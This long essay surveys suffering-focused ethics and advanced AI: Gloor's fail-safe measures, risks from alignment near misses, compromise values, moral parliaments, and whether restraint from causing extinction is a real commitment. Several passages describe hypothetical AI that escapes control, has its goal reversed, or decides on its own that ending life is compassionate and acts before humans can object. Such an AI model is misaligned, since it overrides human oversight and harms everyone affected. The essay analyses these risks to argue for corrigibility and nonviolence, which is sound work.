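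Moret considers Yudkowsky's objection that including animals could be dangerous for people, because animals' wishes are so different from ours. Predators, for example, might want violence. Moret replies that the wishes of the potential victims would count too, and that wanting to avoid extreme suffering is probably the strongest desire any sentient being can have. That makes disaster less likely but doesn't guarantee that people would like everything such an AI did.

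## Which values do suffering-focused researchers want advanced AI to have?

The suffering-focused researchers who have written most about AI mainly want to make the worst futures very unlikely, and they want whoever shapes AI to take other people's values into account. An AI that minimised all suffering would have a reason to kill everyone, and they don't propose building one.

### Avoiding the worst futures first

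A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that, barring luck, it would create a utopia mostly free of suffering only if its makers got nearly everything right. The right people would have to build it first. They would need to know what good values are and how to give them to an AI. They might also have to make the AI reason well about decisions and protect it against failures that are hard to foresee. If each of these four things independently had an even chance of going right, the chance of all four going right would be one in sixteen.

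Gloor therefore recommends that people who care mainly about suffering work on what happens when something goes wrong. He describes three kinds of failure:

- **Bad goals.** The makers give the AI exactly the goals they wanted, but the goals are bad. It might ignore the suffering of animals, punish people its makers hate, or give everyone now alive a galaxy to rule as they please, including the few who enjoy cruelty.
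- **Near misses.** The makers mean well and almost succeed. For example, the AI might fill space with beings that are meant to be happy, but a mistake in its instructions makes them miserable.
- **Lost control.** The AI pursues a goal nobody intended and causes suffering as a by-product. It might build huge numbers of worker machines that can suffer, or simulate the evolution of life in so much detail that the simulated animals feel pain.

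Gloor calls his proposals "fail-safe" measures because they are meant to limit suffering if control fails. Researchers could first solve the problems that lead to the worst near misses, or concentrate on the type of AI whose failure would cause the most suffering. They could also give an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety test. Gloor thinks people with almost any values would find these measures good or at least unobjectionable. That is plausible for most of the measures, but he admits it would be difficult to choose safety tests everyone could agree on.

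In a later essay, Gloor considers what people with "downside-focused" views should prioritise. In practice, these views recommend making bad things less likely. This group includes strict negative utilitarians and, roughly, anyone who thinks that preventing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest possible happiness.

Gloor compares two futures that each have a 10 per cent chance of happening. In one, life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now. In the other, a civilisation settles space and fills it with misery. If the first future contains 1 unit of suffering and the second contains a million, a guaranteed way to turn the first into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units on average, whereas making the second one percentage point less likely would prevent 10,000. Gloor hopes for paradise, but he thinks downside-focused people should leave that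 work to others.

### Why he thinks alignment is probably good

Work on AI alignment tries to make AI pursue the goals that people intend. An uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, but it wouldn't leave the universe empty, so preferring an empty world isn't a reason to want this work to fail. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the AI would probably settle space itself, and it might create enormous numbers of suffering minds along the way. Extinction caused by a pandemic, by contrast, might prevent space settlement altogether.

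An AI that cared about suffering would accept slightly less efficient machines to avoid creating miserable ones. Gloor therefore thinks alignment work is probably good on downside-focused views. He isn't certain, because the work might also turn some failures into near misses, and the worst near misses might contain more suffering than the average uncontrolled AI would cause.

| Outcome | Suffering | Chance without the extra work | Chance with it |
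|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| Near miss | N | 5% | 10% |
| Fully aligned AI | 0 | 15% | 40% |

In this invented example, the extra work prevents 0.3 × 100 = 30 units of suffering from uncontrolled AI and adds 0.05 × N units from near misses. It reduces total suffering only if N is below 600, that is, if the average near miss is less than six times as bad as uncontrolled AI. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a suffering-focused person can't assume that every kind of alignment work helps.

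Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers give little thought to the worst cases, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. He favours making AI corrigible, so that people can correct it after they discover a mistake. He also suggests first building a limited AI that would make the world more stable and give everyone time to think. He thinks early AI shouldn't try to represent human values completely.

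### The case for compromise values

None of Gloor, Sotala and Baumann says outright that an AI with compromise values would be better, even by suffering-focused standards, than one with suffering-focused values. Gloor comes closest in 2016, when he lists an "uncooperative" AI among the bad outcomes, for example one that maximises happiness and gives no weight to other value systems.

Sotala and Gloor illustrate the danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally, and considered a miserable life as bad as a happy one is good, would accept ten trillion miserable lives to settle space one second sooner. Their objection is to an AI that is reckless about suffering, so it doesn't apply directly to one that minimises suffering. But these researchers' other arguments give suffering-focused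 people several reasons to prefer a compromise.

One reason is the danger of conflict. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) calls conflict a key risk factor for s-risks. Baumann thinks nearly all longtermists (people who think it especially important to improve the far future) have a reason to prevent large conflicts, which could also lead to extinction. Sotala and Gloor write that arms races could make it harder to keep AI aligned. If several groups expect the first superintelligence to impose its makers' values permanently, each has a reason to hurry and neglect safety.

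A suffering-focused group that joined this contest might increase the danger even if it had little chance of winning. Suppose the chance of a future full of suffering is 1 per cent under a compromise, while in a contest it is zero if the group wins and 1.5 per cent if it loses. The group would have to win more than one time in three for the contest to be less risky than the compromise, and groups with so few supporters can't expect that.

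Another reason is that an AI with a suffering-focused goal could itself be a near miss. If its makers defined suffering too narrowly, the AI might remove every animal and human because it recognised their pain, and then build billions of machines whose pain it didn't recognise. In a later essay, Gloor similarly warns against fixing a definition of suffering too early, because people might come to care about kinds of mind that they now ignore.

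A reversed goal could be even worse. Sotala and Gloor describe Yudkowsky's concern that if an AI contained a complete measure of what humans value and tried to maximise it, a small error could make the AI minimise it instead. By the same reasoning, an AI that minimised total suffering would already contain the measure it needed to maximise suffering if something reversed its goal.

These examples don't show that a suffering-focused AI would be more dangerous than any other. An AI that wants a universe full of happy beings has a reason to create vast numbers of minds, and a mistake might make them all miserable. An AI that minimises suffering has no reason to create minds for their own sake, so many of its failures might leave a fairly empty universe. An AI with compromise values might also contain a measure that an error could reverse. Yudkowsky proposes never giving an AI a complete representation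 of human values, which is a reason for caution about every ambitious goal.

Extortion is a more specific problem for suffering-focused goals. Sotala and Gloor argue that if an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences would have an incentive to create, or threaten to create, large amounts of suffering to make it do what they wanted. An AI that cared only about suffering would be especially vulnerable because one kind of threat would affect everything it valued. An AI with broader values could also face such threats, but it would have other things to protect by refusing.

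People who expected a suffering-focused AI to end humanity would try hard to stop anyone from building it, and even people who want animals to suffer less would have reason to join them. An AI that protected people's lives and avoided creating miserable workers would have far fewer opponents.

### What each side could secure

Under the bargaining model, a compromise should give each side what it cares about most. For AI, suffering-focused people could ask for safeguards against extreme suffering, while others could get a large and flourishing civilisation. Gloor suggests that an AI creating happy lives might be able to prevent most of the suffering this would otherwise cause, while creating at most 15 per cent less happiness. For instance, it could use worker machines that don't suffer and run fewer detailed simulations of evolution.

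Whether the others would accept a loss of 15 per cent depends on how well they would do in a contest for control of the AI. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, they would refuse to give up more than 5 per cent unless they cared about suffering or expected the contest to do enough damage. The suffering reducers have good reason to look for safeguards that require the others to give up as little as possible, because people with more power are most likely to accept those.

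*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses giving an AI compromise values through an automated "moral parliament". The AI simulates a group of people with different values, who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and it then follows their decision. The paper presents this as a way to reflect moral uncertainty and avoid committing an AI to one value system, but recommends it only in combination with other strategies.

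Suppose a parliament has 60 members who want a large, happy civilisation, 30 who want to protect nature and 10 who want to reduce suffering. If a simple majority decides each question separately, the 60 can win every vote and the other 40 get nothing. If members can trade votes and each decision needs 65 votes, the two smaller groups can block the 60 only by voting together. Even then, the suffering-focused members could lose if the other two groups made a deal without them. The parliament therefore needs rules that protect small groups, and the people who write those rules will have a lot of power.

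The AI's makers would also have to decide who gets a seat. If each human moral view has seats in proportion to its supporters, animals depend on the people who care about them for representation. If animals have their own representatives, someone must decide what those representatives should want, which is as hard as working out what a squirrel would want if it were better informed.

### Should suffering-focused people try to spread their values first?

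A compromise among the people who shape AI would reflect what they value at the time. That worries people who think society is making a terrible moral mistake. Most societies accept factory farming, for example, and a fair compromise among their present values might allow it to continue on other planets. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could amplify "our present moral blind spots" and make them permanent.

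Gloor's later essay gives the fear of permanence some support. He thinks a superintelligence's goals would probably be much more stable than a person's values or a country's constitution, and that it might control the future for millions or even billions of years. If he is right, a value that the AI lacks at the start might never have influence. A writer in a newsletter from Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, thinks that if no objective moral truth exists, people who believe suffering is bad should "fight hard for that view", because future agents may not share it.

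Spreading an uncommon view may also be unusually effective. Tomasik has pointed out that if a thousand people hold a view, 10 converts increase its support by 1 per cent, whereas a view with a million supporters needs 10,000 converts for the same increase. If seats in the parliament were proportional to supporters, doubling a small group would double its influence.

One reply to this argument is that people with other values can spread them too, so much of the effort on each side may cancel out. Another is that the people spreading their values might be wrong, since millions of others have presumably thought as carefully about ethics as any particular activist, and many of them disagree with each other.

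Another reply is that changes in values may not last. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, once estimated that persuading another 10 per cent of the world to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1 per cent through its effect on far-future values. But if AI fixed people's values soon after they changed, they would have less time to drift back. This reply is therefore weakest in the situation that worries value spreaders most, where a superintelligence is close and its goals will be permanent.

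Gloor thinks the argument for preserving humanity's options and letting wiser people decide later is much weaker than its supporters believe. A civilisation of careful, compassionate people who were willing to change their minds would already avoid most of the worst futures. The suffering he fears comes mainly from futures in which such people never gain control, so leaving the decision to them would put downside-focused ethics into practice only where it was least needed. This objection gives people who would only preserve options good reason to work on preventing the worst failures now.

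Gloor rejects sabotage and struggles for control, and recommends giving extra weight to projects that other value systems approve of and less to projects that harm them. He imagines two people who agree that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, and the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. If this difference justified undermining each other's work, even people with identical values would soon be fighting.

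He also suggests that people who are unsure which view they would adopt after long reflection could all support a mixture of the main views, weighted by how likely people are to settle on each one. If 70 per cent would end up wanting above all to create very good futures and 30 per cent to prevent very bad ones, everyone would support a 70-30 mixture, whatever they believe today. This removes the incentive to seek extra influence for one's own view, but people would still need a reasonably accurate idea of what others would conclude, and suffering-focused people and their critics would probably disagree about that too.

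Baumann looks for values that nearly all longtermists would be glad to spread. He lists impartial altruism, concern for all sentient beings and concern for future beings, which are uncommon in society. He also hopes to prevent a permanent dictatorship and ensure that careful reflection, not economic competition, guides new technology. A suffering-focused person can work on all of this without asking anyone to accept that happiness has no value.

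In the discussion below Baumann's essay, a commenter adds, and Baumann agrees, that cooperation doesn't require everyone to work only on shared projects. Some people could specialise in preventing extinction and others in fail-safe AI. If each group halved the risk it worked on, both might prefer the result to what they would have achieved together on a project merely acceptable to everyone. A suffering-focused person might even work on preventing extinction while someone else works on fail-safe AI, if that suited their skills.

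People can promote suffering-focused ethics and still support compromise. Open argument lets others accept or reject a view, and if many accept it, the terms of a fair compromise will change. But persuading an AI company to build in a minority's values without telling anyone would invite the conflict that makes s-risks more likely. If the attempt failed, people would also have reason to distrust the arguments for those values.

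### What developers and animal groups have written

Some AI developers now mention animals in the principles they give their systems. Anthropic trains its Claude models to revise their own answers in light of principles it has written, in a document it calls a constitution. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) quotes the constitution's reference to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". Animal Ethics calls the reference a limited step, but thinks it shows that including animals is technically possible.

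The phrase alone doesn't determine how much an animal's suffering should count, or whether an AI should ever interfere with wild animals. It is compatible with vaccinating foxes, but someone who thinks all foxes' lives are bad could read it as a reason to remove them. An AI's actions would depend on its other principles and on how it learned to weigh them.

Animal Ethics doesn't ask companies to make minimising suffering an AI's only aim. It describes three levels of concern for sentient beings:

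| Level | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Strong | Give weight to the interests of all sentient beings, even when this requires large sacrifices elsewhere |
| Basic | Avoid causing serious harm to them when it can do so without significant sacrifice |
| Minimal | Avoid describing animals as mere objects or their suffering as trivial |

It describes the strong level as hard to achieve widely now because institutions and cultures would resist it, so it proposes the other levels as immediate steps. At the basic level, for example, a self-driving car would take a slightly different route if doing so spared animals and had very little downside.

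The basic principle covers a being's important interests as well as its suffering. If an animal wants to keep living, it plausibly has an important interest in doing so, which gives the AI a reason not to kill it just to prevent later pain. The principle also limits the harm that the AI itself causes, whereas an objective of minimising suffering would make the AI responsible for ending all suffering. This makes the principle a good candidate for a compromise. Its weakness, from a suffering-focused perspective, is that factory farming might continue wherever ending it would require a significant sacrifice.

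The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* examines how laws, policies and norms for AI could reduce suffering as effectively as possible. It proposes comparing problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. Researchers could then check whether measures designed for other purposes, such as AI evaluations or restrictions on AI use, also reduce suffering, and suggest changes if they don't.

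The proposed field would focus on suffering "though not necessarily exclusively". In a separate piece on protecting animals, the Center for Reducing Suffering says that humanity will presumably have to work out how to control AI systems' goals and "what we collectively want those goals to be". The word "collectively" suggests that the Center doesn't expect suffering-focused people to choose the goals alone, but it doesn't commit the Center to any particular compromise.

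### How much to leave open

The Anima International article looks for the smallest set of values that would make a future shaped by AI reliably good for animals. The writer arranges possible values from general ones, such as compassion and fairness, to specific ones, such as using gene drives to abolish suffering in wild animals. The writer is 98 per cent confident that people should treat animals as sentient, and 85 per cent that AI should reduce suffering and increase happiness. Animal ethicists, according to the article, are divided or have no idea on harder questions, such as how much a shrimp matters compared with a pig or how far to intervene in nature.

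The proposed minimum might be as simple as teaching AI to extend compassion and fairness to every being capable of suffering or autonomy. Fewer, more general values should more easily win support from AI companies and the public. Anima International suggests that animal advocates could even work with people concerned about digital minds, without emphasising animals at all.

There is also a practical reason for simplicity. The writer doubts that current training methods can make an AI give a moral belief exactly 85 per cent confidence and act accordingly. Training might only teach it to repeat the number. In a project the writer managed, most current models said that animal welfare was important when asked directly, but they differed widely in whether they defended it when it conflicted with something else or the user objected.

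Companies could instead train AI on many specific decisions that people largely agree on, such as buying meat from better-treated animals when it costs only a little more. Nobody knows whether an AI trained this way would make good decisions about, say, ending predation. The article gives this problem high priority because the questions too hard to include in training may matter most in the long run.

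If an AI's values leave a question open, people won't necessarily be the ones to answer it. The writer expects superintelligent AI to decide such questions eventually, and would rather trust it than humans with the hardest ones. But an AI that had learned compassion might conclude, like the one in Metzinger's thought experiment, that the compassionate choice is non-existence, and act before anyone could challenge its reasoning.

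AI that people can correct, which Gloor prefers, would deal with part of this problem. An AI could start with concern for all sentient beings and leave wild animals' future undecided, but be unable to make large, irreversible changes without broad human agreement. This would protect wild animals and people if the AI reached a mistaken conclusion. It would also delay help for animals whose lives really are terrible, and it would leave the final decision to humans, most of whom still accept factory farming.

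## Would the commitment hold if its supporters could act alone?

Most reasons suffering-focused writers give for rejecting extinction depend on consequences. People who tried to cause extinction would probably fail, make enemies, drive away allies, or find out too late that they were wrong. A critic can accept all of this and still ask what suffering-focused ethicists would do if none of it applied. If strict negative utilitarians would cause extinction as soon as they safely could, they are holding back now only because it is not yet safe.

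The critic wants to know whether the restraint is a commitment, which people keep even when breaking it would serve their aims better, or a strategy, which they drop when it stops serving their aims.

Three conditions would put this to the test. With overwhelming power, nobody could stop the group or punish it. With perfect secrecy, nobody would ever learn who was responsible. With complete certainty, the group would have no doubt that its moral view was right and that its plan would reduce suffering. Each ground for restraint fares as follows if only one of the conditions holds:

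| Ground for restraint | Overwhelming power | Perfect secrecy | Complete certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the facts, such as whether most wild lives are bad | Survives | Survives | Lapses |
| Doubt about one's own moral view | Survives | Survives | Lapses |
| Gains from compromise | Lapses | Lapses where cheating would go unnoticed | Survives |
| Damage to reputation | Mostly lapses | Lapses | Survives |
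| Danger of giving an AI such values | Survives in part, since the AI might misread its goal | Survives in part, for the same reason | Survives in part, since people would still fight over the AI |
| Evidential cooperation with distant agents | Survives | Survives | Survives, except for someone certain of causal decision theory |
| A duty not to kill | Survives | Survives | Survives |

No single change in the supporters' circumstances would remove all their reasons for the commitment. Even if they could defeat everyone on Earth, they would still have to consider whether animals' lives are bad and whether a later civilisation would cause more suffering than ours. They would still need allies if they were certain about these questions but weak.

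Power and certainty together are much more dangerous. Only evidential cooperation and the duty not to kill would still restrain a group that had both, and it wouldn't even need secrecy, because nobody would be left to blame it. Evidential cooperation is a strategy, since its supporters hold back to get more of what they value elsewhere. It also restrains only those who accept some unusual reasoning about choice. The duty not to kill isn't a strategy, but many suffering-focused pluralists think other moral considerations can outweigh it.

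Nobody has ever had this combination of power and certainty, and perhaps nobody will. But people act on what they believe about their position. A scientist who wrongly thinks that a gene drive will remove a species painlessly and without side effects will behave just like one who is right. Strategic reasons restrain only people who realise that they are weak, visible or fallible, and fanatics often fail to realise this.

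### Nonviolence as a fixed rule

Ajantaival thinks "minimise suffering" is a poor instruction to act on directly, even for someone who accepts it as the ultimate aim. He instead recommends virtues and commonsense prohibitions, absorbed so deeply that people can't break them whenever it suits them. His rule against violence is absolute in practice but not in theory. He quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who calls himself nearly a pacifist but accepts that violence may be unavoidable in exceptional circumstances. Ajantaival worries that people easily convince themselves their own circumstances are exceptional, when they rarely are.

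A fixed rule can do better than careful judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 people wonder whether killing someone would reduce suffering, and it really would in 100 of the cases. If their investigations give the right answer 99 per cent of the time, 99 people correctly conclude that killing would help and 999 wrongly conclude the same, so about 91 per cent of the people who feel justified are mistaken.

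If a justified killing prevents G units of suffering and a mistaken one causes L units, allowing people to use their judgement is better than a fixed rule only if

99G > 999L,

so G has to be about ten times L. If wishful thinking lowers people's accuracy to 90 per cent, 90 people are right and 9,990 are wrong, and G has to be 111 times L.

Someone who believes they can end all future suffering will think G is far more than 111 times any ordinary harm. Ajantaival can answer that L might be just as large, because he considers the erosion of nonviolence a prime risk factor for astronomical suffering. But nobody knows either number, so the case for the rule depends on an estimate that a determined person could dispute.

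He also describes mistakes people make when they picture an empty world as their goal. They may treat it as the only ideal, although a world of perfectly untroubled lives would be just as good by their own standards. They may think that reaching it justifies any risk, although a consistent consequentialist has to count everything that happens, including the harm done in getting there. And they may plan as if everyone else would go along. If a small group tried to close all factory farms by force, it would probably fail, turn more powerful people against its ideas and perhaps make the whole world more ruthless.

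The point about small groups no longer applies once a group is powerful enough to succeed, but the other two still do. The choice of ideal matters more for a powerful group, because one that could painlessly end all lives might also be able to make many of them much better.

Ajantaival adds that minimalists accept fewer justifications for hurting others than people who think happiness can outweigh suffering. In his view, only preventing a greater hurt could justify it, which rules out killing people to replace them with happier ones. But someone who expects astronomical suffering in the future could justify almost anything as a way to prevent it.

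The fixed rule makes the strategy last longer without changing its basis, which is that following the rule prevents more suffering than judging case by case. Someone who had both power and certainty would no longer have that reason, and keeping the rule would be wrong by the theory's own standard. The presidents and dictators whom Knutsson thinks might do best to calculate are also the people most likely to have the power.

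A person can still become committed to the rule itself. Someone who has lived by nonviolence for decades may be unable to kill even when their theory recommends it, and this matters more to potential victims than what the theory implies. But the protection is less secure if the person remembers why they adopted the rule, because they may one day decide that the reason no longer applies.

### Behaving well as a basic part of morality

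In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) thinks that nothing has positive value, that every realistic future is awful and that an empty world is the best possible one. His top priority is preventing extreme suffering. Yet he also thinks people should be considerate and honest rather than manipulative or ruthless, and he doesn't derive this from the results of such behaviour. He insists that these ideas are "not merely rules of thumb" and regards them as being as fundamental to morality as anything is.

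He therefore disagrees with indirect utilitarians, who recommend honesty because it usually has good results. Knutsson thinks this makes honesty depend too much on luck, since he can easily imagine realistic situations in which dishonesty and manipulation would have the best results. He holds that a deceitful act can be wrong even when it leads to the best outcome.

In one thought experiment, Knutsson imagines people who always act perfectly but have selfish motives and sadistic desires, and who would severely harm others if they got the chance. He thinks they have moral flaws even though they never do anything wrong. A negative utilitarian who refrains from killing everyone only while too weak to succeed isn't a sadist, but would also do terrible harm if given the chance. By Knutsson's standard, being disposed to kill everyone is already a moral flaw, even while the person behaves peacefully.

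This makes his restraint a commitment. Being considerate still matters to him when nobody is watching or the other person can't fight back. It would still matter if he became completely sure that preventing extreme suffering comes first, because he accepts both ideas and being sure of one doesn't cancel the other.

Knutsson also avoids the pressure that comes with holding a general theory. Some people accept that their favourite theory permits something monstrous because every theory has counterintuitive implications. He replies that if all existing theories are so problematic, we don't have to choose any of them. He also thinks some people come to see the monstrous act as desirable and behave accordingly.

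None of Knutsson's principles always overrides the others, so how firm this commitment is depends on the case. He says that reducing extreme suffering tends to be a very important consideration. Suppose someone owes a friend $100 and could use the money to spare a stranger hours of agony. Most people would let the friend wait. If promises can give way to preventing enough suffering, perhaps consideration for people's lives can too, and no act could prevent more suffering than one that prevented all future suffering.

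Knutsson would presumably say that killing everyone is clearly immoral and that sound judgement doesn't lead to it. He thinks his view avoids such implications partly because it has no central principle that could produce them. That is a fair reply to anyone who tries to derive mass killing from his view, but it also means that outsiders can't derive a firm prohibition from it and have to trust the judgement of whoever holds it. An absolute rule against killing innocent people would be easier to rely on, although it has its own problems with risk.

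### Virtue when nobody knows the long-term effects

Complete ignorance can undermine strategic restraint, as certainty can. Some philosophers suspect that we have no idea which of our actions will make the distant future better or worse, a problem called long-term cluelessness. If they are right, we can't say that an attack would increase the risk of astronomical suffering, or that cooperation would lower it. The arguments from reputation and compromise would then no longer apply to the long term, where most of the suffering is at stake.

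Vinding doubts that we are so ignorant, but in 2025 he wrote two essays on what to do if we are. In the earlier one, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he argues that even someone concerned only with reducing suffering can give some weight to consequentialist views with an adjusted scope, which still offer practical advice. In the later one, he sets consequences aside and asks how a morally excellent person would respond to suffering. He answers that such a person would be compassionate, proactive and honest.

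Vinding imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing many people. The general could stop them immediately, but his usual moral views give him no guidance because he can't predict the long-term effects. A compassionate person would obviously end the torture anyway. Vinding thinks our agreement with this lends some support to the idea that virtue can guide us when we can't calculate the consequences.

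Virtue in this sense includes being effective. Saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive seems more compassionate than saving 10, even if nobody knows which choice will lead to less suffering over all time. A virtuous donor might likewise prefer a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering to one picked at random.

This approach still works when people can act in secret or have power over others. A decent general doesn't torture prisoners even when he is sure nobody will find out, and his decency matters more because he has an army. The approach also reverses a common worry about cluelessness, because if no argument from consequences counts against being a good person, people lose their usual excuses for behaving badly.

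But Vinding presents virtue partly as a fallback for cases in which other views give no advice, and he allows that someone might reasonably follow those views whenever they do. A strict negative utilitarian who took this approach and was sure that killing everyone would end all suffering would get clear advice from their own theory and never turn to virtue. Virtue becomes a commitment only for people who also give it weight when it conflicts with their calculations.

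Someone could also twist the virtues to fit the theory. A person who thinks life consists only of degrees of suffering might see a painless killing as an act of mercy. This is a serious problem, because compassion does sometimes lead people to end a life, as when a vet puts down a badly injured dog. But it is much less plausible to call it mercy to kill healthy people who want to live. Compassion for someone ordinarily includes caring about what they want, and honesty and respect would require asking them. Animals can't answer, so these virtues protect them less well.

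### Giving up the chance to act alone

One could make it harder for anyone to act on bad reasons instead of trying to change those reasons. One such proposal came out of an online debate about Knutsson's paper on world destruction. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked whether utilitarians really accept that killing everyone would be right if happier beings took our place.

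Carl Shulman, who took part in the debate, isn't a utilitarian, though he is more sympathetic to consequentialism than most people. His main objection to replacement is contractarian: he looks for rules that people with different values could agree to live by. But he also thinks that utilitarians have reasons of their own to commit to not harming the rest of society, even when they could, because others will then trade with them instead of fighting them.

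The landscape example shows why a promise alone isn't enough. While the suffering reducers are weak, they gain 50 points by promising never to remove the animals, if others believe them. If they later become strong enough to do as they like, they gain another 40 by breaking the promise. So a group that cares only about its score should want to bind itself now, even though it will later want to be free of the commitment.

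Knutsson imagined a totalitarian leader who can ignore everyone else's wishes, has never committed himself to anything and could now kill and replace everybody. Knutsson asked whether it would be best, by utilitarian standards, for this leader to commit himself to nonviolence at that moment. He also doubted that people can reliably change their own ideology, and pointed out that it wouldn't be enough if only most of them succeeded.

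Shulman answered that even this leader would have practical reasons to hold back. He might be living in a simulation designed to test how he behaves, or he might meet aliens. His choice might also be evidence about what dictators on other planets do, which is the reasoning behind evidential cooperation. Knutsson worried about making everyone's survival depend on such speculation, which a flaw in the argument or a new scientific discovery could overturn.

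Knutsson also objected that moral theories apply to everyone, not only to their supporters. Suppose a dictator who has never heard of utilitarianism is about to kill everyone out of hatred. We can still ask whether the theory implies that he would be acting rightly. Advice about protecting a movement's reputation or keeping its promises doesn't apply to him, because he doesn't belong to the movement. If killing everyone would minimise suffering, a strict negative utilitarian has to call it right. Self-binding may make the theory's supporters safer to live with, but it doesn't answer this objection.

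Shulman partly conceded this, accepting that the leader would commit atrocities if the case were described so that no practical reason against it remained. He concluded that everyone else should stop such people from gaining this kind of power while they still can. He thinks this applies even more strongly to negative utilitarians, because their theory is further from what everyone else values.

Since people may find it hard to bind themselves psychologically, Shulman suggested things they can do in public:

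- visibly refrain from seeking unaccountable power to harm others
- make such power harder for anyone to obtain
- transfer power to people with less radical views
- be transparent and accountable to those people

Keeping the commitment might require a negative utilitarian who works on gene drives to refuse sole control over any release and let colleagues who disagree about ethics inspect the work. A wild animal charity whose staff include people with similar views might give outsiders a veto over irreversible projects. Traditional utilitarians would have matching obligations. Those who expect machines to be happier than people shouldn't seek sole control over technology that could replace us, and should support rules that stop their allies from gaining such control.

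Knutsson denied that negative utilitarians deserve more suspicion than traditional ones, and thought the same concern applied to anyone who believes a great enough goal can justify killing. That would include some people who aren't consequentialists, and many who think the far future matters so much that the few billion people alive today hardly count. He is right that the danger isn't confined to one theory. But a traditional utilitarian who wanted to replace a happy population would need a way to kill everyone and a way to create something better, while a strict negative utilitarian would need only the first.

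Visible restraint also makes negative utilitarians easier to trust. As Knutsson observed in the same debate, a consequentialist theory may require its supporters to say whatever will have the best results, so it is hard to find out what they would do. A negative utilitarian's assurance that they would never press the button is therefore weak evidence. Handing the button to a committee is much stronger evidence, and it still protects people if the negative utilitarian was lying or later changes their mind.

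Accepting external limits is still a strategy for people who do it only for the benefits of cooperation. But unlike an inner rule, external limits can keep working after those people's reasons no longer apply, as long as they can't undo the limits. This works best if they accept the limits early, since people who already have overwhelming power don't need to accept any.

The commitment to cooperation has no force where everyone agrees. Wei Dai imagined that almost all humans have become utilitarians and settled the universe before someone invents a way to replace people with happier beings. There would be nobody left to bargain with or reassure, and utilitarianism would imply that everyone should give up their lives. Michael St Jules found this much less repugnant, because people would be acting on their own beliefs without necessarily harming anyone else. A suffering-focused version would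 be harder to accept even if every human consented, because ending all suffering would also mean killing animals that had not consented.

Shulman's proposal would also require a sacrifice from suffering-focused people. They would hand power to people with less radical views, most of whom accept factory farming and some of whom would like to spread wildlife to other planets. A negative utilitarian who agrees to this can still argue, vote and campaign against both, but has to accept that the majority may not listen.
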